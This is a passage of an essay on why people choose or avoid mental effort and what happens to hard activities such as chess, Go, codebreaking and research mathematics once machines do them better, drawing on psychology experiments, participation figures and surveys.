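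People in these experiments didn't choose the harder task, so the results can't show that they would seek out this kind of meaning. A person can also find something meaningful and not want to repeat it. Inzlicht's team asked people about 40 to 50 everyday activities, such as bathing, going to parties and doing taxes. People said they got less pleasure but more meaning from activities that took more effort. The effort needn't be what makes these activities meaningful, because activities that take effort, such as homework and exercise, may matter more for other reasons. But the pattern explains how psychologists who call effort unpleasant and those who call it valuable can both have good evidence.

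### Effort or nothing

Nearly all the experiments in the previous section offered people a choice between more work and less. Outside a laboratory, someone who doesn't have to work may have nothing to do. *Do humans prefer cognitive effort over doing nothing* (Wu, Ferguson and Inzlicht, 2023) reports 12 studies in which participants chose repeatedly between a mental task and no task.

Researchers first ran a pilot study to check that people avoid effort in an online version of the demand selection task. The 49 participants could add either one or three to each digit of a four-digit number. They chose to add three, the harder sum, only 39% of the time. In later studies, the easier option was usually a blank screen with the words "do nothing". Most of the tasks and the blank screens lasted ten seconds.

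| Study | Effortful option | Alternative | Participants | Choices each | Effort chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add 3 | Do nothing | 63 | 40 | 60% |
| 2 | Add 3 | Do nothing | 63 | 80 | 58% |
| 3 | Add 1 | Do nothing | 123 | 25 | 50% |
| 4 | Add 1 | Do nothing | 62 | 40 | 49% |
| 5 | Add 1 | Do nothing | 146 | 40 | 46% |
| 6 | Add 1, 2, 3 or 4 | Do nothing | 105 | 40 | 55% |
| 7 | Stroop task | Do nothing | 83 | 40 | 54% |
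| 8 | Stroop task | Watch a computer do it | 124 | 40 | 63% |
| 9 | Stroop task | Watch a computer do it | 90 | 100 | 67% |
| 10 | Count pictures | Look at the pictures | 166 | 25 | 59% |
| 11 | Count pictures | Look at the pictures | 161 | 40 | 51% |
| 12 | Stroop task, in a laboratory | Do nothing | 39 | 100 | 40% |

In the Stroop task, people see the name of one colour written in another, such as "red" in green, and have to name the colour of the letters. This takes effort because people read the word almost automatically. In the counting task, pictures of benches and umbrellas appeared one after another, and participants had to keep a separate count of each.

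On a simple average of the 12 studies, people chose effort about 54% of the time. Wu and colleagues pooled the results and found a small preference for effort (d = 0.21). This means that the typical study's average was above an even split by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people varied. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.41, so the data only just ruled out the possibility of no preference.

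The preference for effort also depends on which participants are included in the analysis. Wu and colleagues recruited 2,311 people, including those in the pilot, and kept 1,274. They dropped people who failed attention checks or got too many answers wrong. The largest group they dropped, 780 people, had admitted to doing something else during the study, such as looking at their phones or switching to another tab. With looser rules or no exclusions, people on average had no preference between effort and doing nothing. The safer conclusion is that people don't generally avoid effort when the alternative is to do nothing, though it is doubtful that they prefer it.

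The odds that participants would choose effort also fell by about 1% with each choice. In the laboratory study, they chose the Stroop task 50% of the time over the first 25 choices, 48% over the first 40 and 40% over all 100, which works out at about 35% for the last 60. By the end, they were clearly avoiding it. They had also found the Stroop task almost as boring as doing nothing, whereas people in most of the other studies had found the effortful task much less boring than doing nothing. A puzzle that stays fresh might hold people's interest for longer than the Stroop task did.

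Wu and colleagues checked whether people chose effort because they felt they should earn their pay. In Studies 10 and 11, they paid some participants 50% more than others and found no clear difference in their choices. People who generally try to make a good impression were no more likely to choose effort. People who scored high on need for cognition chose it somewhat more often, but the correlation was only 0.16.

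In the pilot, people preferred adding one to adding three. They then preferred adding three to doing nothing, yet they were indifferent between doing nothing and adding one, or slightly preferred doing nothing. No fixed set of values for the three options could produce all of these choices, because adding one would have to be worth both more and less than adding three. The comparisons involved different people and fairly small differences, so chance may have played a part. But it seems likely that people judge effort partly by the alternative, so that adding three seems like needless trouble when they could do an easier sum, but gives them something to do when they would otherwise face a blank screen. If so, the cost c in the model at the start depends on which other options a person can see.

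### Watching a computer do the work

Studies 8 and 9 come closest to the choice that AI offers. Participants could do the Stroop task themselves or watch a recording in which the computer completed it. The words on the screen were the same either way. In Study 8, people did the task themselves in 63% of their choices. Wu and colleagues registered Study 9 in advance and gave participants 100 choices instead of 40. People did the task themselves in 67% of them. These were the strongest preferences for effort in the series, and in Study 9 the preference persisted through a long session.

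Wu and colleagues had expected the recording to be more attractive than a blank screen because it gave people something to look at. If anything, people found it less attractive, since they chose the Stroop task only 54% of the time when the alternative was a blank screen. The two figures come from different participants, so the comparison isn't exact. They wonder whether people missed the sense of being in control, which seems plausible.

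The experiment is an imperfect model of delegation because its participants had to stay and watch, so it is weak evidence that people would rather do a task than have a machine do it. Someone who asks an AI system for a report can go for a walk or answer messages while it works. Much of the attraction of delegating is the time it frees, and in these studies participants had nothing to do with that time. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that effort is more appealing when the alternative is doing nothing, because people give up so little by choosing it.

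Their exclusion rule makes this problem worse. They dropped people who had looked at their phones, which made sense for the study because those people weren't really doing nothing. But looking at a phone while the computer works is very close to what an AI user does. About a third of the people they recruited admitted to doing something else, and the main results leave them out.

The Stroop task also produced nothing anybody needed. In the model's terms, w was zero, so the computer's main advantage, a good result for little work, had no value. A closer experiment would give participants a task whose result mattered to them, let them hand it over, and let them do as they liked until it was finished.

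The studies may be a better guide to jobs in which people supervise an automated system. A person who must watch every step an AI system takes has little to do but gets little free time. Some people in that position may well take the work back simply because watching is dull.

### Is it so bad to be alone with one's thoughts?

People often cite an experiment with electric shocks to show how much humans hate doing nothing. In *Just think*, Wilson and colleagues (2014) left people alone in a bare room for up to 15 minutes and asked them to entertain themselves with their thoughts. In one study, participants could also press a button to give themselves a shock. They had already felt the shock and had said they would pay to avoid feeling it again. Even so, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women pressed the button at least once, including one man who pressed it 190 times.

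The study doesn't establish that people find their own thoughts worse than an electric shock. If they did, there would be little hope that they would think for pleasure once AI had taken over their work. Most participants, 24 of the 42, never pressed the button. Those who did might have been bored or curious, and a single press in 15 minutes doesn't suggest that someone was desperate to escape their thoughts. In *Is thinking really aversive?*, a reply to Wilson's paper, Fox and colleagues (2014) objected more generally that participants' ratings were generally near the middle of the scale, so people had found the experience mildly enjoyable or unremarkable, and few had found it awful. By Wilson and colleagues' own figures, about half of the participants rated their enjoyment above the midpoint.

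Thinking with no task and no materials is also unusual. A chess problem, a book or an argument with a friend gives people something to think about. The shock study suggests that many people struggle to entertain themselves with only their thoughts. That matters for people with a lot of empty time, but they will rarely be in a bare room and will nearly always have a phone.

### Because of the effort, or despite it?

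David and colleagues think that people play chess despite the effort, because rewards such as winning, feeling competent and gaining rating points outweigh it. Players may truthfully say that they enjoy chess, but that doesn't mean they enjoy the strain of calculating ten moves ahead.

This account can also cover people who score high on need for cognition. David and colleagues suggest that such people either care more about feeling competent or feel competent more often because they tend to be good at hard mental tasks. They predict that even these people will find the effort itself unpleasant. The prediction is risky, which is to the account's credit, but nobody appears to have tested it properly with activities people choose for themselves.

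The pointless sums are the hardest result for this view to explain. Adding three earned nobody a prize or a rating point, yet people found it more meaningful than adding zero. David and colleagues could reply that adding three made people feel competent, and some participants did report this. But the people who added zero presumably got nearly everything right too, and they felt less competent. Success seems to make people feel competent only if they have had to work for it.

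People may choose hard tasks because they want mastery and put up with the effort it takes, or because effort is part of what makes mastery worth having. Both explanations can fit the same person at different times. A hiker may want each hour of a climb to be easier and still be glad, the next day, that the climb was hard.

André and colleagues think that people avoid only wasted effort, and that effort itself is neutral, like spending money. Their evidence includes research on children. According to Neuroscience News' *Humans Avoid Wasted Effort Rather Than Exertion*, ten-month-old babies try harder at a problem after watching an adult persevere, and children of about six smile more after succeeding at something difficult than at something easy. André argues that neither would happen if effort were inherently unpleasant. The smiles don't establish this, because they came after the effort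 was over, so relief or the contrast with the effort could explain them just as well.

Inzlicht, Campbell and Saunders (2025), in *Effort paradox redux*, propose three ways to resolve the paradox:

- **It may be an illusion.** People feel good about an outcome and mistakenly credit the effort that led to it.
- **There may be no conflict.** People seek effort only where it brings the greatest reward, as the law of less work allows.
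- **It may be useful.** A dislike of effort prevents people from doing too much, and a taste for it prevents them from doing too little.

The first two explanations both support the view that people choose hard tasks despite the effort. Inzlicht himself gives the first some weight, telling Hidden Brain that there is sometimes "revisionist history" about hard experiences such as raising children, because people want to believe the effort was worth it. Under the third, people can seek effort for its own sake, up to a point.

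The answer probably also varies. Marcowski, Bialaszek and Winkielman (2025) built a model in which effort has both drawbacks and benefits, and their relative weight differs between people and situations. For example, someone might enjoy working on a difficult proof but resent filling in a difficult form later the same day. This model fits the evidence better than treating effort as only a drawback or only a benefit.

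### When an easier way appears

These explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when AI can produce the same result with no effort. The predictions are inferences from each explanation, since the studies above didn't test them directly.

If people have been mistaking their pleasure in results for pleasure in effort, they should give up the effort easily. A gardener who says she loves digging may really love having a garden. She might refuse a robot at first, but after a season with one she would be just as happy and wouldn't miss digging. On this view, what people say about enjoying hard tasks is a poor guide to what they will do once they have tried the alternative.

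If people seek effort only for its rewards, their willingness to keep thinking for themselves depends on whether AI can supply those rewards too. AI can supply a finished report, but it can't make someone better at chess by playing their moves for them. People would therefore probably keep the hard part that produces the reward and delegate everything around it. Someone learning Italian, for example, would have AI make the vocabulary cards but memorise the words unaided.

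Erik Bijleveld, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, thinks that effort feels bad. But he told Radboud University that while AI may spare people some unpleasant moments at work, it may also make the outcomes less rewarding, because hard work makes them more meaningful. This is the IKEA effect in reverse, and it gives people a reason to do some things themselves. They can easily miss that reason when they choose, because the effort is obvious and the satisfaction comes later. Inzlicht, for example, admits that he wants to stay at home before almost every social occasion, although he enjoys them when he goes.

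If people need a certain amount of effort, we would expect those who lose some at work to look for it elsewhere. An accountant whose job has become mostly checking might take up bridge or the cello, while one with an exhausting job would come home and watch television. Delegating work to AI would therefore lead to more hard hobbies, at least among people who had been making about the right amount of effort before. They would stop adding effort once they had enough.

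If effort is rewarding in itself, people should turn down help even when they could take only some of it. Suppose an AI system offers the office worker a hint whenever the crossword gets difficult, which cuts the effort from 3 to 1. If the pleasure stays at 5, the crossword's value (pleasure minus effort) rises from 2 to 4, and the worker should welcome the hints. If much of the pleasure came from the struggle, and the hints reduce that pleasure to 2, the value drops to 1, and the worker should refuse them. Refusing wouldn't prove that people like effort, since a hint also spoils some of the achievement. But if people took every hint and enjoyed the puzzle just as much, it would be hard to argue that they had wanted the effort.

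Other people's behavior may also matter. In 12 studies with 1,957 participants, Zohar and Inzlicht found that people exerted themselves more when the norm was high effort, but no less when the norm was low effort (cited in Lewis, 2026, a roundup of new research in *Inside the Mind*). If that holds outside the laboratory, a chess club or a reading group could keep its members thinking hard even when most people around them have stopped.

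The activities most at risk are probably those people do partly for pleasure and partly to produce something others can use. A volunteer who translates leaflets for a charity may enjoy the work, but the charity needs the leaflets. Once AI can translate them in seconds, the volunteer is in the same position as the fundraisers who lost interest in a gruelling event when they saw an easier way to raise the money. Crosswords are safer because people do them for pleasure and nobody needs the answers.

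## What happened to hard activities after machines could do them better?

In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in a six-game match. A free program on an ordinary phone now plays far better than either. If people thought hard only when there was no easier way to get the result, few would still play chess.

Chess is thriving. Chess.com, the largest chess site, had one million members in 2010, 10 million in 2014, 100 million in 2022 and 200 million in 2025, according to its *Chess Stats* page. Many of those accounts are probably dormant, so daily use is a better measure. The site averaged 9.7 million users a day in the first quarter of 2026, up 17.7% on a year earlier, and hosted 2.6 billion games that quarter, according to its *Board Report* (2026). The daily users are about 4% of the site's 252 million members, and about one in 850 people worldwide.

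None of this shows that computers made chess more popular. Chess.com didn't exist in 1997, so it has no figures from before Deep Blue to compare, and some of its members already played in clubs or at home before they moved online. Lockdowns and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* brought in many players in 2020, and neither had much to do with chess programs. The programs probably helped a little, since they give people a coach and an opponent at any hour. Still, the number of people playing is large and growing, 29 years after machines became better at chess.

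### Cheating at chess

Chess also offers a rare, if rough, count of people who delegate an activity they chose for themselves. A player who copies moves from a chess program has handed over all of the thinking, and Chess.com closes the accounts of players it catches. TarjeiJS, in *100,000 Accounts Closed Per Month As Chess.com Eyes New Anti-Cheating Measures*, put the closures in 2025 at about 0.3% of monthly active users. The site closed 152,000 accounts in January 2026, or 0.52% of active users, according to its *Fair Play Update* (2026). It closed another 148,623 in June, including 18 that belonged to titled players, according to *Bears, Bullet, Brilliant* (2026).

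These figures miss people who cheat without getting caught, and they include other offences, such as losing on purpose to get weaker opponents. The increase since 2025 could mean more cheating or better detection. If the site caught different people each month, half a percent a month would add up to about 6% of a steady group of players over a year.

Even so, most players seem to make their own moves, although they have a perfect shortcut and usually no money at stake. The threat of losing an account presumably stops some of them from cheating, so the figures can't show what people would do if engines were allowed. Those who cheat presumably want the win or the rating more than the game. In the model, they have a high w, like the crossword solver who is after a large prize.

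### Go and marathons

Computers took longer to beat the best players at Go, an older board game with far more possible positions than chess. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Lee retired in November 2019. He told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became number one, there was an entity that could not be defeated. He had also fallen out with South Korea's association of professional players, so AI may not have been his only reason.

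Lee's explanation is about status. Once a machine is better, people can no longer play in order to be the best player there is, but they can still play to beat a relative.

Most professional Go players carried on, and they got better. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues published an analysis of 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a Go program stronger than any human to estimate how each move changed the player's chance of winning, compared with the move the program would have made. The quality of human moves had changed little for decades, then rose markedly after AlphaGo. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these were better than the new moves of earlier years.

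Some of the improvement may come from memorising what programs play, especially in the opening, where the same positions recur. Still, the players had to find the rest of their moves alone at the board. The study is weaker evidence about people who don't have to perform, because professionals play for prize money and rankings. It also doesn't measure how many amateurs still play.

Running is an extreme physical case, because trains had already been faster than runners for more than half a century when the first Olympic marathon took place in 1896. Running USA, a trade body, estimated that marathons in the United States had about 25,000 finishers in 1976 and about 507,000 in 2010. This was a rise from about 0.01% of the population to 0.16%, although people who ran several races count more than once. The London Marathon had 6,255 finishers in its first year, 1981, and more than 56,000 in 2025.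 Trains and cars may have contributed to this growth, but only indirectly, since people who sit all day at work and on the way there have more reason to take up running.

### Why a shortcut doesn't spoil a game

Nobody decided that the subway had made marathons pointless when a runner was accused of riding it during one. In 1980 Rosie Ruiz crossed the line first among the women in the Boston Marathon. A witness soon said that Ruiz had travelled part of the previous year's New York marathon by subway, and New York officials annulled her result there. Some days later Boston officials, who had concluded that she joined their race near the end, took away her title.

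The philosopher Bernard Suits explained why in *The Grasshopper*, a book of 1978. He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His full definition has four parts, which a marathon illustrates:

- **A goal that makes sense outside the game.** The runner wants to get to a certain line, about 42 kilometres away.
- **Permitted means.** The runner may go on foot.
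- **Rules that forbid easier means.** The runner may not take a bicycle or the subway.
- **A certain attitude.** The runner accepts the rules because they make the activity possible, and not for some other reason, such as a fear of trains.

On this definition, a game always has an easier way to reach its goal, because the rules create the game by forbidding one. A golfer, for example, could carry the ball to the hole by hand. A chess engine is another shortcut for the rules to exclude, and it takes nothing from a player who wants to reach checkmate within the rules. A runner may enjoy the effort or merely put up with it for a medal, so the definition doesn't settle whether people choose hard tasks because of the effort or despite it.

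The definition explains how people can go on playing after a better machine arrives, but it doesn't predict whether they will want to. It also assumes that players can keep to the rules. A crossword solver can do that alone, but a chess player depends on the opponent's honesty. If enough opponents secretly used engines, honest players would in effect be competing against machines, and many would presumably stop.

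Correspondence chess gives some idea of what happens without a rule against engines. Its international federation lets players consult them, and nearly all the games in its recent world championship finals have ended in draws. It attracts far fewer people than ordinary chess, though its slowness would put many people off in any case.

### Sums and directions

Before computers, people did most of their hard thinking for practical reasons, such as adding up a bill to find out what they owed. Pocket calculators became cheap in the 1970s, and a phone now does the same job, so an adult rarely has to work out a sum by hand. People probably do fewer sums in their heads than they once did, but the decline is difficult to measure because good figures for the earlier period are hard to find.

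The best-studied effect of calculators is on schoolchildren, and it looks favourable. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, one of 79 classroom studies and the other of 54, in which using calculators improved students' skills in calculation and problem-solving. These students still had teachers who set them problems and expected them to learn, so the result shows that a machine needn't ruin a skill that a school still requires. It is weak evidence about adults who no longer have to use the skill.

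Navigation has followed a similar course. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2015, 67% of American smartphone owners said they at least occasionally used their phones for turn-by-turn directions while driving. Since 64% of American adults owned a smartphone, that was about 43% of all adults. Here the machine is plainly the cause, because following its directions replaces working out the route, which drivers used to do themselves.

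Relying on satellite navigation may also weaken spatial memory. A 2020 study by Dahmani and Bohbot, cited by Margondai and colleagues, found that habitual users had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years. The study began with 50 drivers and retested only 13, so it is weak evidence. People whose spatial memory is failing might also rely on navigation more, although the heavy users didn't report a poorer sense of direction to begin with.

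In the model, both of these skills have a high w, because most people want the total or the destination, and a low m, because they get little from working it out. They delegate as soon as k, the bother of using the machine, is small enough, even without pressure from an employer or examiner.

Mental arithmetic and map reading also survive as games. At the Mental Calculation World Cup, which began in 2004, competitors multiply eight-digit numbers in their heads. Orienteers race through unfamiliar country with a map and compass, and their rules forbid other aids to navigation. In both cases the skill stays much the same while its purpose changes. But the skill can become much less common. A few dozen people compete at the World Cup, whereas almost everybody once had to check their change in their heads.

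### Reading

Reading for pleasure is harder to reconcile with the idea that enjoyable activities will survive. An analysis published by Jessica Bone and colleagues in 2025 used data from more than 236,000 people who took part in the American Time Use Survey between 2003 and 2023, each reporting everything they did on one day. The share who read for pleasure on an average day fell from a peak of 28% in 2004 to 16% in 2023, a decline of about 3% a year.

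The figure covers reading on a single day, so it understates the share of Americans who read at all. The survey also counts celebrity magazines and philosophy alike, so it measures hard thinking only loosely. The people who did read spent slightly longer on it in 2023 than in 2003. Reading seems to have become the habit of a smaller group who are fairly keen on it.

Reading for pleasure declined even though no machine could do it for people. AI can summarise a novel, but nearly all of the decline happened before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Smartphones are a more likely cause, but they can't have started the decline, because the first iPhone went on sale three years after the peak. Television, the internet and longer working hours for some people are other possible causes, and a survey of how people spend their days can't show which was responsible.

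The reading figures show that machines can also end a hard activity by giving people something else to do. A satnav takes over the task of navigating, but a reader who puts down a difficult book to watch videos on a phone hasn't delegated the reading. The theory that effort feels unpleasant when people have better uses for their attention predicts this switch.

### Programming contests

Programming contests are facing the same problem as chess, but over a few years instead of decades. AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, has changed its rules because of AI. Its heuristic contests use problems that nobody is likely to solve perfectly, so competitors keep experimenting to improve their scores. Until August 2026, they could use generative AI for ideas and code, as long as they didn't fully automate the trial and error.

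AtCoder prohibited generative AI in its short heuristic programming contests from 29 August, apart from some translation and code completion. In *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026), the organisers explain that AI can now do well from the problem statement alone, which makes it hard to ensure that competitors' own reasoning still affects the results. They also worry that people who can pay for better AI gain an advantage. They allow code completion because typing out long programs by hand would be too great a burden, and because these tools don't yet do much of the competitor's thinking.

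AtCoder has therefore had to decide which difficulties are worth keeping. For its longer contests, it plans one division for humans only and another in which it assumes everyone uses AI. It is also considering an official AI service with a fixed allowance for each competitor. That would allow AI again, so the organisers don't regard the ban as final.

Advent of Code, a set of programming puzzles released every December, is a less clear case. It dropped its global leaderboard in 2025. One participant's blog post, *big changes for advent of code 2025* (2025), argues that AI and very fast solvers had already made the leaderboard pointless, since those at the top were finishing both halves of a tough puzzle in under a minute. But Eric Wastl, who creates the puzzles, gives other reasons. He writes that the leaderboard caused a lot of stress, that some people attacked the site's servers, and that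 many wrongly concluded from their times that they were worse programmers.

AI may have added to that stress, but Wastl doesn't mention it as a cause. He does ask people not to solve the puzzles with AI, and compares doing so to sending a friend to the gym and expecting to get stronger. This is only advice, and people who compete on private leaderboards, which the site links to (Advent of Code, 2026), can agree on their own rules.

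The number of people taking part in Advent of Code has fallen since 2023. The number who solved at least half of the first puzzle rose from 304,393 in Advent of Code (2022) to 344,315 in Advent of Code (2023). It then fell to 290,785 in Advent of Code (2024) and 221,550 in Advent of Code (2025), 36% below the 2023 figure.

| Year | Days of puzzles | Solved at least half of the first puzzle | Solved all of the last puzzle |
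|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 25 | 304,393 | 14,072 |
| 2023 | 25 | 344,315 | 12,943 |
| 2024 | 25 | 290,785 | 17,620 |
| 2025 | 12 | 221,550 | 21,011 |

The drop probably looks larger than it was, because people can still solve old puzzles, and more time has passed for them to solve those from earlier years. Wastl also notes that people use the puzzles to prepare for job interviews, train staff and teach university courses, so some of the missing participants may never have been doing them for fun. Others may have left because there was no longer a leaderboard.

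Meanwhile, more people finished the last puzzle. The shorter calendar partly explains the increase in 2025, but not in 2024, when completions rose by 36% from the year before even though fewer people started. The puzzles may have been easier, or AI may have helped some people with the hardest ones. A count of correct answers doesn't show whether someone thought for three hours or pasted the question into a chatbot.

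### Codebreakers and mathematicians

Amateur codebreakers have had only a few months to get used to machines that are better than they are. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers, told AFP that people had used AI to crack most of them since mid-September (*‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*, The Straits Times, 2026). Some of this work takes very little human direction. *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of a man who only asked OpenAI's model to try some unbroken messages from Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. The model picked a message, guessed that it contained a repeated place name, wrote software to test the guess, and found the key.

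Tomokiyo is excited to see the old problems solved but has "mixed feelings" because AI seems to have solved them so easily. A fellow codebreaker told him, "I feel useless." Neither says whether he will keep breaking codes for pleasure.

The codebreakers' hobby is more exposed to machines than chess is. Two people can start a new game of chess whenever they like, but only one person can be the first to read a letter that has baffled everybody for 200 years. Anyone can still work on a solved cipher without looking at the answer, as people do with crosswords, whose setters already know the answers. That preserves the puzzle but not the discovery or the feeling of being useful to historians. Codebreakers who mainly want those things have lost much more than those who like puzzles.

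Carter Church, a 27-year-old AI engineer, had a different experience. He used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals, which took six hours. He needed to learn very little about codes or the period, yet he told AFP of "an unbelievable sense of satisfaction and excitement" when he saw the result. No one had required him to do it, so pressure can't explain why he delegated the work. But he might never have attempted the letter without AI, in which case using it didn't replace any thinking he would otherwise have done. His delight suggests that people can enjoy a result without struggling for it.

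Unlike codebreakers, most mathematicians are paid. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, conducted between 17 September and 8 October 2026. By then AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids. About 70% of those who answered said they had become less likely over the previous couple of months to stay in academic mathematics. The survey spread through mailing lists and word of mouth, so people with strong feelings may have been more likely to reply.

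That 70% measures how people feel about a career rather than about mathematics. Many of the written answers concern funding, jobs and the risk that somebody with AI will publish first. Others concern enjoyment, and respondents disagree about what is enjoyable. One person had used AI to settle several research questions and was excited to understand the solutions, but missed the fun and reward of struggling with a problem. Another feared that relying on AI would make mathematics less fun, and hoped to avoid using it much but wasn't sure that would be possible. A third didn't enjoy the "maximum AI" version of mathematics and might prefer to leave.

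Some respondents were untroubled because they cared about the answer. "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine," one of them wrote. Another thought that if mathematics is beautiful in itself, it is illogical to give it up because AI is better at it. In the model's terms, w is high for people like these because they value the result, and AI gives them more of it, while those who miss the struggle are losing m.

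Some survey responses also clearly support the view that people delegate under pressure. One respondent would "strongly prefer to never use AI in math" but felt obliged to keep up with colleagues who did, and would gladly follow rules that limited it. Another said the temptation to skip days of struggle was impossible to resist when people who understood less could produce the same results. These mathematicians want something like AtCoder's human division. But a third had spent two weeks on a technical proof that turned out to be wrong, then saw AI find a much shorter one at once. That respondent decided not to do such proofs by hand any more and now concentrates on the more conceptual parts of the work. The effort had come to seem meaningless, and less competition wouldn't necessarily change that.

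Brandenberger and colleagues asked whether people would still want a career in mathematics if their main creative task were to understand and explain proofs. They didn't ask whether people would do mathematics unpaid, so it's unclear what would happen if the jobs disappeared while there were still problems to work on.

Suits imagined almost this situation in the last part of *The Grasshopper*, where he describes a Utopia in which machines do all the work and everything worth knowing is already known. A character called William Seeker still wants to discover truths for himself, and he can if he doesn't look up the answers, so science has become a game for him. But Suits wasn't confident that people would be content with this. In his Utopia, they come to feel that lives made up only of games are scarcely worth living, and then persuade themselves that houses built by hand are better and that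 solved problems need solving again. Some of the mathematicians' answers suggest the same unease. People who took up research to add to human knowledge may not be satisfied with solving puzzles, even very good ones.

### What the survivors share

The cases vary in several ways that might affect whether people carry on.

| Activity | Human opponents | Rule against machines | Visible progress or status | Valued mainly for the result | Outcome so far |
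|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes | Yes | Ratings and titles | No | More players |
| Professional Go | Yes | Yes | Rankings and prizes | No | Better play, though Lee retired |
| Marathons | Yes | Yes | Times and medals | No | More runners |
| Advent of Code | If wanted | Advice only | Stars | No | Fewer starters since 2023 |
| Reading for pleasure | No | No | Little | No | Long decline |
| Everyday sums | No | No | Little | Yes | Mostly delegated |
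| Finding the way | No | No | Little | Yes | Mostly delegated |
| Historical ciphers | Rivals to be first | No | Credit for solving | Partly | Uncertain |
| Research mathematics | Rivals to be first | No | Papers and posts | Partly | Uncertain |

People quickly hand over to machines the activities they value only for the result, as we would expect from Suits's definition. It is less clear why they keep doing the others. Chess, Go and marathons all have opponents, rules and status, so we can't tell from them which of the three matters most. Opponents probably matter a good deal, because an engine can make better moves but can't give anyone the satisfaction of beating a friend. Opponents also give people a reason to enforce the rules.

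Reading shows that enjoyment alone isn't enough to keep people at a hard activity. A reader has no opponent waiting for the next move and no rating that falls if they stop. But marathon running was once obscure too, and reading groups give some readers company and a deadline. Each activity was also affected by different outside influences, such as television series or the job market, and nine cases are too few to average these out.

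### Hobbies that nobody counts

Chess is an obvious example of an activity that survived after machines became better at it, but survivors are easier to find than activities people gave up. Chess has websites, champions and a company that publishes quarterly figures, whereas an abandoned activity usually leaves no organisation to record its decline. Schoolchildren once learned to extract square roots with pen and paper, and some must have enjoyed it, but no organisation counts the adults who still do it for pleasure.

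Judging only from the hard activities that people still do risks survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that remain visible. Suppose machines overtook people at 100 demanding pastimes, and 90 faded away while ten kept an active following. Someone who later looked for examples would easily find the ten and might conclude that people nearly always carry on, even though only 10% of the pastimes had survived.

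The same bias affects the individual cases. People who had already left mathematics by September were unlikely to receive a survey meant for graduate students and postdocs. The Go study includes Lee Sedol's moves only up to his retirement. Chess.com can count people who play today, but not people who lost interest in 1997 and never opened an account.

A fairer test would start with a list made before the machines arrived, such as the pastimes in an old time-use survey or the clubs in a 1960s town directory. Researchers would follow every activity on the list and compare those that machines took over with similar ones that they didn't. Stamp collecting and brass bands may also have lost members, though machines don't do either better than people, so a decline alone wouldn't show that machines were the cause. Chess shows that a hard activity can flourish for decades after machines surpass people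 at it, but it would take such a comparison to show how often that happens.

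## Does dislike of effort explain when people turn to AI?

Drivers who follow a satnav avoid the effort of working out a route, but they also save time, make fewer mistakes and use something already on the dashboard. Any of these could be the reason they use it, and the same is true of someone who has a chatbot write an email. Experimenters can separate the reasons by changing one at a time, and psychologists were doing this with reminders before ChatGPT came out.

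### Setting too many reminders

Sam Gilbert, a psychologist at University College London, developed a computer task in which people can either remember something or leave themselves a reminder. They drag numbered circles to the bottom edge of a box in order. Now and then a new circle appears in a different colour for two seconds, which means it must go to the edge of that colour when its turn comes. Participants can keep this in mind, or they can move the circle next to that edge straight away so that its position reminds them later.

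As described earlier, a circle remembered unaided is worth 10 points, and one remembered with a reminder is worth fewer. The experimenters measure each person's accuracy with and without reminders, and work out when reminders are worth using. Someone who gets 60% right from memory and 100% with reminders should switch to reminders when a circle remembered with one is worth more than 6 points. If that person already switches at 4 points, the bias is 6 − 4 = 2, and using reminders at that value earns them an average of two points less per circle than relying on memory.

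*Optimal Use of Reminders* (Gilbert, Bird and colleagues, 2020) found that people on average use reminders more than they should, and later experiments confirmed this. One cause is a lack of confidence. In one experiment, researchers gave some participants easier practice than others, and described the same performance as excellent to some and as leaving room for improvement to others. Praise and easy practice made people more confident but no more accurate, and those who became more confident used fewer reminders. *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading* (Boldt and Gilbert, 2019) found the same link among people who had to think of using reminders themselves.

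Confidence can't be the whole explanation, though. People who had both easy practice and praise overestimated their memory but still used too many reminders. If misjudging their memory had been the only cause, they would have used too few.

To test whether people were also avoiding effort, Chhavi Sachdeva and Gilbert paid participants according to their performance. If people choose too many reminders only because they misjudge their memory, payment shouldn't change their choices, because they are already trying to score as many points as they can. If they are also sparing themselves effort, they should rely on memory more when points are worth money. Payment reduced the excess use of reminders but didn't eliminate it. In their review of this research, Gilbert and colleagues conclude that the wish to avoid effort contributes too.

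Money might also have made people compare the two offers more carefully. Engeler and Gilbert (2020), in *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting*, mention poor arithmetic, a wish for steadier scores and a fear of looking stupid as possible causes of bad choices. But they point out that poor arithmetic wouldn't explain why people err in one direction.

Engeler and Gilbert had tried to correct people's beliefs about their memory. Over nine practice rounds, participants predicted how well they would do and then learned whether they had been overconfident or underconfident. Their predictions improved, but their use of reminders didn't. In Ngai and Gilbert's *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (2026), which used only five rounds, participants who made predictions and received feedback did choose reminders more sensibly, in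 experiments with 164 and 416 people. Predictions without feedback didn't help.

Ngai and Gilbert had added a £1 bonus for the top half of scorers. Perhaps people act on greater confidence in their memory only when they have a reason to put up with the effort of using it. But Ngai and Gilbert had also made the task more sensitive, which could equally explain the new result.

In a reminder study that Gilbert and colleagues review, younger adults set too many reminders for how good their memory was, while older adults had no clear bias. If dislike of effort were the main cause, we would expect the opposite, because older adults in the N-back experiment described earlier gave up much more money than younger ones to avoid hard thinking. Confidence explains the difference better, since the younger adults underrated their memory and the older ones didn't.

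Habit matters as well. When experimenters made people either use reminders or rely on memory, and then let them choose, people tended to stick with the method they had been using.

### Asking a chatbot to add 27 and 56

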